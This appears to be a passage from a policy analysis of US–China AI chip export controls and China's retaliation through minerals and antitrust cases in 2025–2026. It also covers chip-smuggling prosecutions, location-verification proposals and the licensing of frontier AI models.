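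Beijing's limits also support part of the case for selling chips. Trump, David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, all argued that American chips would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Beijing apparently agreed, since otherwise it would have had less reason to limit imports. But this also makes sales a poor way to weaken China's chip industry, because Beijing can stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips even though they may prefer them.

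Beijing's reasons for resisting are less clear. One explanation is that it stopped trusting American supply after the 2022 controls, and that the reversals over the H20 deepened its doubts. Another is that it would protect young Chinese chipmakers from any strong foreign competitor, however reliable. China's earlier conduct favours the first explanation, because Nvidia still dominated the Chinese market before 2023, years after Beijing had set its self-reliance goals. But China had few AI chips worth protecting in those years, so both explanations may be partly right.

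### Orders for Chinese chips

No public figures show how Chinese companies changed their orders for domestic chips after each decision, but the indirect signs don't suggest that orders fell. Huawei has been able to raise its prices, and Alibaba launched a new AI chip of its own in September. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Global Times, reports that SMIC's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 123.4% higher than a year earlier. SMIC also makes chips for many other products, so its profit is only a rough guide to demand for AI chips.

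The H200 could have weakened demand for Chinese chips without reducing their sales. Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million AI chips and Chinese factories can make 1 million. If the companies import 600,000 American chips, the factories still sell everything they make, and the shortage shrinks from 1 million to 400,000. Only imports above 1 million would reduce the factories' sales. Huawei can't currently meet demand, so shorter waiting times and lower prices would probably be the earliest signs that American chips were hurting it.

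Too few H200s reached mainland China to test the predictions about their effects. Saif Khan had feared an influx of computing power and Sacks had hoped for a setback for Huawei, but neither could be large while most of the chips stayed elsewhere.

There is better evidence that Chinese companies want more American chips than they can get. CNA cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with US rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Smaller buyers turned to intermediaries. H200 servers are expensive partly because of Beijing's own limits, so their price does not measure the effect of the American controls alone. Servers with banned Blackwell chips were offered for more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million.

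### The tightening of November 2026

The rule of 16 November 2026 restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. The next day, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but did not explain why. Its decision removed less computing power than the licence figures suggest, because Beijing was already keeping most of the H200s out. The rule probably matters more, since Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips abroad without importing them.

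On 17 November SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9%, while those of two Chinese model developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI), fell by 6.5% and 6.8%, The Business Times reported. Investors expected the rule to send customers to Chinese chipmakers and leave developers short of computing power. Both effects could happen together, but neither would be evidence that Chinese chip technology will advance faster, because customers who had to buy from SMIC would raise its sales even if its technology did not improve faster.

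Other news also moved these shares. Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls, had resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal that also raised security questions. The Business Times' *China AI stocks, hyperscalers hit by signs of tougher US tech curbs* mentions US plans to block imports of Chinese data-centre equipment and a Senate bill to end China's normal trade status. With so much happening in one week, investors could have been reacting to worsening relations in general as well as to the chip rule.

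Companies were more specific with investors. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect training schedules for Tencent's next models. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Alibaba also warned of possible effects on its plans for data centres abroad. Executives rarely exaggerate bad news to shareholders, although the warning would give Lau an excuse if a model came out late.

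The rule also affected chips that Chinese companies design but have made abroad. TSMC and Samsung told some Chinese customers that they were pausing deliveries while they applied for American licences, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. BIS no longer lets Chinese designers rely on independent packaging and testing firms to confirm that a chip falls outside the US restrictions. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC's pause covers controlled orders for chips of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, but nobody has confirmed how many chips it affects. Some phone chips now need licences too. BIS will probably grant them, though the wait could disrupt production.

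These pauses give Chinese designers a reason to move to SMIC, as Huawei did in 2020. But SMIC is already short of capacity, so a new customer may only take production from another. The number of Chinese-designed AI chips could therefore fall, leaving China more self-reliant in manufacturing but with less computing power until SMIC expands.

Beijing has so far been cautious. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A week later it extended a suspension of limits on mineral exports to the United States. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that Beijing keeps "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move goes further. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times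 that China's priority was to wean itself off the United States within two to three years, and that the timeline had accelerated. This was his impression the day after the rule's release, and measurable changes in state funding or factory plans would take much longer to appear.

The American position has also kept shifting. *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump lobbied for him. In early December, Huang again told Congress that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. The United States also announced new 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and warned American companies about doing business in China, according to Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*.

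### How much the reversals can prove

The reversals are strong evidence only that an offer to sell chips did not persuade Beijing to accept dependence on them. It is still unknown whether reliable sales would have. Chinese officials knew that Washington could withdraw a licence, and Congress was pressing it to do so. Copeland's theory about expectations of future trade would predict Beijing's response to such an offer.

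It is hard to tell from Beijing's reaction how much the new rule damaged trust. In November 2026 both governments had reasons unrelated to chips to protect the trade truce, including tariff relief and a summit that same week, so Beijing may have restrained its response even if the damage was serious. Beijing also had a bargaining interest in calling the rule a breach of the two leaders' understanding, so its angry language may overstate the damage.

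AI demand was also growing quickly for commercial reasons. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its capital spending rose 60%. Chinese companies would have wanted many more chips from both Nvidia and Huawei that year under any export policy. Orders for Chinese chips therefore could have grown even if the looser controls had an effect.

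The loosening and tightening lasted about 20 months, and Nvidia delivered H200s in quantity for only a few of them. Chip factories take years to plan and build, so much of the Chinese capacity that opened in 2026 was decided on before Trump approved H200 sales. Although a company can cancel an order for H20s in a week, a government that has started building factories is unlikely to stop because a foreign supplier can sell to it again for a few months.

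## Chinese retaliation through minerals, antitrust cases and purchase bans

China can cut off an export in a day, whereas building chip factories takes it years. It supplies most of the world's gallium and refined rare earths, which go into electronics, cars and weapons, and American chip companies earn billions of dollars from Chinese customers. Since 2023 the Chinese government has used both dependencies as leverage against the United States. If its measures mostly respond to chip controls and grow harsher each time, they support the claim that the controls intensify the rivalry. If they mostly respond to tariffs, or if the two governments negotiate their removal, the controls are less to blame.

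### Which American step came first

The table lists the main Chinese measures up to 2025, each with the American step that most likely prompted it. The dates of the first mineral controls come from Global Trade Alert, which catalogues trade restrictions. Beijing never published its two orders against foreign AI chips, so the table uses the dates of the first press reports.

| Chinese measure | Date | American step before it | Days between | What it answered |
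|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Micron memory in critical infrastructure | 21 May 2023 | Chip rules, 7 October 2022 | 226 | Probably chip controls |
| Licences for gallium and germanium | 3 July 2023 | Chip rules, 7 October 2022 | 269 | Probably chip controls |
| Licences for graphite | 20 October 2023 | Chip rules, 17 October 2023 | 3 | Probably chip controls |
| Licences for antimony | 15 August 2024 | Higher tariffs, 14 May 2024 | 93 | Unclear |
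| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 3 December 2024 | Chip rules, 2 December 2024 | 1 | Chip controls |
| Antitrust case against Nvidia | 9 December 2024 | Chip rules, 2 December 2024 | 7 | Probably chip controls |
| Licences for seven rare earths | 4 April 2025 | Tariffs, 2 April 2025 | 2 | Tariffs |
| Order to stop buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D | 17 September 2025 | New Entity List names, 12 September 2025 | 5 | Probably neither |
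| Worldwide rare-earth rules | 9 October 2025 | Wider Entity List rule, 29 September 2025 | 10 | Export controls |
| Antitrust case against Qualcomm | 10 October 2025 | Wider Entity List rule, 29 September 2025 | 11 | Probably export controls |
| Ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres | 5 November 2025 | None; a truce on 30 October | – | Probably neither |

The two long gaps in 2023 are a little misleading, because the United States was also pressing its allies to restrict China. Beijing announced the gallium and germanium licences three days after the Netherlands published limits on exports of lithography machines. It was probably responding to the whole campaign rather than to a single American rule.

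Official texts rarely establish whether a Chinese measure is retaliation. When China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) banned mineral exports to the United States in December 2024, it cited national security and non-proliferation, and its *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) does not mention chips. But the ban came one day after the United States announced new chip controls, which makes coincidence very unlikely and means that officials had chosen their response in advance. They already had the legal means to respond, because China's new regulations and control list for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, had taken effect on 1 December, a day before the American announcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *China's New Export Control Framework*.

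Beijing's two orders against foreign AI chips, like its limits on the H200, fit its push for self-reliance better than the pattern of retaliation. Nvidia had designed the RTX Pro 6000D for China to comply with American limits, but the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing it and cancel their orders. The data-centre ban came six days after the two presidents agreed a truce. According to Reuters, state-funded projects that were less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign AI chips they had installed.

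### How each tool works

Under export licensing, a Chinese exporter has to tell MOFCOM who will use the goods and for what. The ministry can then approve, refuse or delay the sale. It can also judge applications more or less strictly without changing the list of controlled goods. The December 2024 notice made refusal the default for gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds, and it required stricter checks on buyers of graphite. It also threatened legal action against anyone in a third country who passed these goods on to American buyers.

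China has since suspended that part of the notice, but its exporters still need licences. During the suspension, MOFCOM reviews their applications normally instead of presuming refusal, according to UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026). BIS made a similar change when it began reviewing H200 sales case by case. A separate Chinese ban on exports to American military users remains in force.

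The rare-earth rules of October 2025 went much further. China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) covered magnets, magnet parts and the metal targets that chip factories use to coat wafers, even if a foreign company had made them. The company would have needed a Chinese licence to export these goods if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. For example, a $500 motor with 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets would have needed a licence.

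China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) would have decided case by case whether to allow exports for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or for AI research with possible military uses. China had never before required licences for shipments between two foreign countries, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that China also copied a new American rule by extending its restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by a listed company. The rules on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Beijing suspended them in November.

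Antitrust law gives China leverage over companies that have already done business there. In 2020 its market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling those customers its best chips. The regulator opened a case in December 2024 over a suspected breach of the conditions and announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, during US–China trade talks in Madrid. Chinese law allows fines of 1% to 10% of a company's annual sales. In the Qualcomm case, the company allegedly failed to properly report its purchase of Autotalks, another Israeli company.

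China can close part of its market through a security review, without any finding about competition. In May 2023, its internet regulator said that Micron's products posed serious security risks, gave no technical details, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Micron estimated that the ban put a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk. The company never recovered that business, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that it planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China.

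In 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued two decrees that put companies under more direct pressure. Mondaq (2026) describes their main powers:

- Under Decree 834, officials can investigate foreign companies that interrupt supplies to Chinese ones, and can respond with trade restrictions, investment bans or visa suspensions.
- Under Decree 835, the Ministry of Justice can declare a foreign law improper and forbid people in China to comply with it. Companies that help to enforce such a law may have their assets frozen, and Chinese businesses that lose money as a result can sue them.

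China could in principle use either decree to punish a foreign supplier that obeys BIS by cutting off a Chinese customer. Neither decree has detailed guidelines, so much depends on how officials use it. Decree 834 also restricts unlawful information-gathering about supply chains within China. This restriction seems aimed at people who collect evidence for foreign sanctions, but its vague wording could also discourage independent researchers from studying which chips Chinese companies use.

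### Market shares and shortages

China's control over these materials varies. The figures for gallium, graphite and antimony are US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, taken from The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The figure for rare earths comes from the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

| Material | Typical uses | China's share of world supply |
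|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power electronics, radio chips | 99% of primary low-purity production |
| Rare earths | Strong magnets | Over 90% of refining |
| Natural graphite | Batteries | About 80% of production |
| Antimony | Flame retardants, semiconductors | 36% of mining |
| Germanium | Infrared lenses, optical fibre | Largest producer, share not published |

Even a fairly modest share can move prices, because other producers can't expand quickly. The European price of antimony trioxide, a compound used in flame retardants, more than tripled between January and late November 2024. Gallium prices also jumped after licensing began in August 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Western governments were funding new refineries, but none was likely to produce much within a year.

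The rare-earth licences of April 2025 did the most visible damage. In May, China exported 74% fewer rare-earth magnets than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. AI developers were affected less directly, because AI processors consist mainly of silicon, and gallium matters more for the power supplies and optical links around them. The October rules could have hurt chipmaking if Beijing had enforced them, since chip factories need coating targets, and lithography machines contain powerful magnets.

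The April licence requirements, China's most effective measure so far, were a response to tariffs. Beijing would probably have imposed them even if Washington had never restricted chip exports.

### The deals of 2025

The United States and China first tried to negotiate an end to their restrictions on each other in Geneva in May 2025. According to the White House (2025), China agreed to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. American officials soon complained that China was still issuing rare-earth export licences too slowly. At the end of May, the United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China promised in London to issue the licences faster.

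The clash that autumn followed the same course on a larger scale. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025) reported that the rule reached about 20,000 Chinese firms. China responded with its worldwide rare-earth rules, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks after China announced its rules, the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, and settled.

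The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, held off a further 24-point rise and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. It did not carry out the 100% threat. China suspended the October rules and its retaliation over the port fees. But the two governments described other parts of the deal differently:

| Issue | White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) | Statement by MOFCOM |
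|---|---|---|
| October rare-earth rules | China suspends them | China suspends them for a year |
| General licences for minerals | China will issue them, in effect removing all controls since 2023 | Not mentioned |
| Cases against American chip companies | China will end them | Only the "handling of individual cases" |

According to *Trump Tariff Deal With China Opens Door For "Operation Warp Speed 2.0"* (2025), Bloomberg reported that China would end its cases against Nvidia and Qualcomm, among others. China also suspended its December 2024 ban, although neither published account named the notice that imposed it.

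American limits on AI chips did not appear in either account. Trump approved H200 sales 39 days after the Busan meeting, but nobody has published evidence that he had promised this in return for minerals. The only technology restriction Washington openly gave up was the month-old Affiliates Rule.

### New restrictions during the truce

The differences between the two accounts caused trouble within months. The American fact sheet had said that China would effectively end its mineral controls. In May 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed continuing concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, which China again agreed to address. Yttrium and scandium are among the seven elements that have needed licences since April 2025, and the Busan deal left that requirement in place. On 6 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused China of not fully keeping its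 promises on rare earths. UDN reports a think tank's claim that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75% in the year after Busan, but does not name the think tank or explain the figure.

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of companies that it says support the Chinese military. Two weeks later MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* says the ban is largely symbolic for China's magnet exports but threatens American hopes of an independent supply chain. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) reports that China also barred its government agencies from buying from 46 American companies. Many of these are arms makers, which were unlikely to receive such orders anyway.

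In the next round, on 5 August, MOFCOM imposed stricter reviews on drone parts bound for the United States, prohibited dealings with seven American organisations and opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run foreign software. These measures had little to do with AI chips. Global Times (2026) reported that MOFCOM was responding to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms equipment, and to sanctions over alleged forced labour. A ministry spokesperson called the measures "generally restrained" but promised more if Washington added new restrictions.

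In November Beijing faced a much more serious chip restriction, the American rule on remote access, and did less about it:

- On 9 November, a week before the rule, China extended its pause on the October 2025 rare-earth rules to 10 January 2027.
- On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, MOFCOM said it broke an understanding between the two leaders and promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.
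- On 24 November, after a summit in Shenzhen, China extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027.

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund interprets the last step as a longer suspension of restrictions aimed at the United States, not the end of Chinese export control (VOA, 2026). She notes that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal.

On 30 November, China turned to a newer industry, announcing that exporters of certain advanced humanoid and other legged robots would need licences from 29 December. The FCC had restricted some foreign robots in July. MOFCOM justified the controls on military grounds, saying such robots can do reconnaissance and dispose of explosives, and it had notified countries with which it holds regular export control talks, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*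 (2026). Hours after the announcement, three American agencies warned companies that Beijing was trying to stop them from finding suppliers outside China. MOFCOM rejected the warning the next day and named the remote-access rule among its complaints.

### An escalating spiral

Much of this record looks like the security dilemma. In 2023 China required licences for two metals. By October 2025 it was claiming authority over foreign-made goods that contained a trace of Chinese rare earths. It put 67 organisations on its Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024. In May 2026 its officials first used their power to forbid compliance with American sanctions.

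China also drew on the American rules it objected to. It claims authority over foreign-made goods, much as the United States does over chips made abroad with American technology, and it introduced its 50% test ten days after the American one. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* quotes MOFCOM calling Chinese laws defensive, while American officials say China has turned rare earths into a weapon.

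China's strong position in certain technologies explains some of the growth in its export controls more simply than retaliation does. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University says in The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) that China is "systematically identifying and controlling" technologies in which its companies play a key role. Chinese firms shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, and a country with that large a share might well want to control exports even without a dispute with the buyer. But the new export licences could slow China's own companies abroad, and shares in Unitree Robotics fell by as much as 9.2% after the announcement.

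China's retaliation has also been milder than one would expect in a pure spiral of escalation. Kok (2026), in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response*, describes the June measures as tit-for-tat but measured. MOFCOM answered the Pentagon's list with new restrictions but has so far answered the November chip rule mainly with warnings, even though the chip rule mattered far more to China's AI companies.

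### An exchange of hostages

The other possibility is that each country holds something the other needs and does not cut it off as long as the other shows restraint. China's account of the Busan deal comes close to making such an exchange explicit, since MOFCOM listed the pause of the Affiliates Rule and the pause of the October rare-earth rules as a single item. China has made a similar offer to Europe. In October 2026 a spokesman said China would keep easing approvals of rare-earth licences and hoped that European governments would help with licences for Chinese buyers of dual-use goods, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

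Such an arrangement can restrain two governments that don't trust each other, because each can punish a breach immediately. Two-month extensions suit this purpose. China's pauses expire on 10 and 27 January, while data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get American licences. Before the remote-access rule takes full effect, Beijing can therefore decide whether to bring back its mineral restrictions.

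The arrangement did not prevent the remote-access rule, which weakens this account. Washington restricted AI chips during the mineral pause and Beijing extended the pause anyway, which would be surprising if China were supplying minerals in return for restraint on AI chips. It seems more likely that China mainly gets lower tariffs, limits on new blacklists and continued talks in return, though it may still hope to add AI chips to the bargain.

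The evidence therefore fits an exchange of hostages better for tariffs and the Affiliates Rule than for AI chips, while new restrictions build up more slowly around that exchange. Neither the exchange nor the build-up does much for mutual trust. American magnet buyers now face the same problem as Chinese chip buyers, because a foreign government can change the terms every few months. On Copeland's argument, both countries should expect the worst and look for other suppliers.

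The American government has already invested in MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the two producers that China put under export controls in June. If these companies succeed, a Chinese threat to withhold magnets will be much less effective, and Washington will have less reason to hold back on chip export controls. Similarly, if progress in chipmaking meant that China no longer needed American chips, it would gain less by continuing to sell its minerals.

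## Secrecy, smuggling and chip tracking

Each government can see from trade records when the other cuts off a mineral. AI chips are harder to track because a server can change hands several times after it leaves the factory, and a buyer who can't get a licence has good reason to hide the purchase. If the controls leave each country less able to see what the other is building, agreements become harder to verify and each country is more likely to overestimate its rival.

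### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a company in South-East Asia pose as the final user and buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of these servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. H200 servers sold in China that autumn for about $37,500 per chip. At that price, $510 million would buy about 13,600 chips, more than six times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

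The defendants allegedly showed the manufacturer's inspectors thousands of dummy servers, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. No court has yet tested these accusations. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

A larger case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 that rents out AI chips. Mozur and Satariano's *How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions* reports that it bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and that Alibaba was its biggest customer and financial backer. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts Megaspeed's contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware at US$13.3 billion, which may include purchases that were not completed.

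Renting chips to a Chinese company from a data centre abroad appears to have been legal until November 2026, whereas shipping them to China without a licence was not. The case therefore depends on where the chips went, and the public evidence on that is thin:

- Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local arm and found unused server racks but no chips, according to an unnamed official in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). He said investigators believed that much of the hardware had gone to China.
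- Two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).
- The documents behind the $13.3 billion figure don't identify the final users or show that any hardware reached China, as Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* points out.

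Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls, and Alibaba denies diverting restricted chips. American investigators have had better access than any journalist but have not publicly established whether these statements are true. They opened the case in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials a month later. The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) set out this timeline in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which announced no charges against the company.

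Six days later BIS added seven companies to its Entity List, including Megaspeed and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. These were the first additions since October 2025, the month of the trade truce, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). President Trump defended the delay, saying Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been careful not to upset China, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The truce may therefore have calmed relations partly because Washington put off acting against suspected smugglers.

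### How much of the secrecy comes from the controls

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a company becoming less open about its hardware. In 2024 it described in detail its cluster of H800s, which it had been able to buy legally. It apparently used banned Blackwell chips for V4, but outsiders learned this only from press leaks and traces in the model's parameters. A company that admitted to using such chips would expose its suppliers to prosecution and might lose its supply.

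But developers also keep quiet for commercial reasons. OpenAI could buy any chip it wanted, yet its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the hardware or computing power used for the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. A Chinese developer's silence is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding something illegal.

Much of China's AI industry would be hard to measure even without export controls. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They attribute this partly to large landlords that have never listed on a stock exchange and to sources that are mostly in Chinese. They count more than 1,000 sites and put their capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this kind of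 data, so it has an interest in presenting other estimates as poor.

Beijing has also limited personal contact. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might have them detained to gain leverage in negotiations. There was a precedent: Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in 2018. Soon after the *Journal*'s report, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. The chip controls may have added to these fears, but a government that considers AI strategically important would probably guard its experts anyway.

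Export controls seem to have reduced Washington's knowledge of China's AI industry more than China's knowledge of the American one. The controls give American companies no reason to hide their chips, and publicly traded companies report their spending to shareholders.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification could restore some of this lost information by letting a chip prove roughly where it is. One version relies on how long a signal takes to travel:

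1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.
4. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 150 km.

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves much less, since the chip could be up to 6,000 km away or close by on a slow connection. The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret, and it can't show who is using the chip, so a chip that Alibaba rented in Malaysia would pass.

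The Chip Security Act might not lead to checks of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro charges. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee's version did not force companies to add location tracking or a remote off-switch. The Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that reliably detects diversion within a year of the bill becoming law, but it could choose inspections or company declarations instead of location tracking.

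Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would give smugglers time to prepare. She is a blogger with no legal training, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest the problem is real. Inspectors would also have to visit many sites in many countries, whereas a server could check thousands of chips every day.

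The chip industry has sent mixed messages about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing. Eastland reports that around the start of December Nvidia announced it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for American government audits.

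### From smuggling checks to treaty checks

Location checks could also help to verify an agreement between the United States and China. If the two countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, for example, each could declare its large data centres and the chips in them, and regular checks would show whether chips had left. The checks would have to cover data centres in both countries, whereas the Chip Security Act covers only chips exported from the United States.

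An agreement would also need a way to measure what the chips do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible tools by how close they are to use. Electricity meters can already reveal a large cluster, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Meters inside the chip could count its calculations directly, and they need not take up much space. One proposed design has 10,000 small security circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

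No working prototype of such a meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough chips. If they started at the end of 2026, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. He warns that chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in so few companies by then. China's move to Huawei chips further limits monitoring, because a meter built into Nvidia's chips can't monitor Huawei's Ascend chips. If the controls speed up that move, they reduce the share of Chinese computing power that meters in American chips could monitor.

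### The back-door dispute

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "back doors", hidden features that would let outsiders track the chips or shut them down. The regulator published no technical evidence but cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, including the Chip Security Act, introduced that May. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued that hidden off-switches would help hackers.

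Two weeks later Reuters reported that American authorities had put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. Investigators had long used such devices in smuggling cases. The report confirmed that Washington was secretly tracking some of the hardware, though the trackers were not back doors in the chips and couldn't disable anything.

Beijing also had a commercial reason to discredit the H20, since it was steering buyers towards Chinese chips. A year later Chinese officials were ready to let in some H200s, which suggests they were not convinced that Nvidia's chips contained off-switches. Still, the suspicion had some basis, and it predated the chip controls. In 2014 journalists published documents from the National Security Agency, an American spy agency, that described how it intercepted exported network equipment to install surveillance tools.

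Location checks could let two governments that distrust each other confirm a few facts without relying on promises. But American politicians have promoted these checks as a way to keep chips from China, so Chinese officials have good reason to see them as part of the export controls. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill also orders a study of further safeguards. Even if the first tracking system could only report a chip's location, Beijing might expect later ones to do more.

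A feature that both sides could accept would probably need a published design that Chinese engineers could inspect, and it would have to apply equally to American data centres. Ansari notes that some researchers already recommend open-source designs for the security processor. Washington could also offer better chips on condition that China accepts location checks, much as it once offered the Soviet Union large computers in return for inspections. China has less need to accept such an offer than the Soviet Union did, because it can turn to Huawei for chips instead.

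### Licences for AI models

In June 2026 the US government extended export licensing from chips to finished AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, from its Mythos and Fable lines, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

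Fear of cyberattacks explains this decision better than the contest over chips. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model could find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and this ability reportedly prompted the directive. In November 2025 the company had also disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Yet the directive also restricted allies, which would have been unnecessary if its only target were China's AI industry. The chip controls mainly served as a model for the directive, since the Commerce Department was already used to licensing AI hardware.

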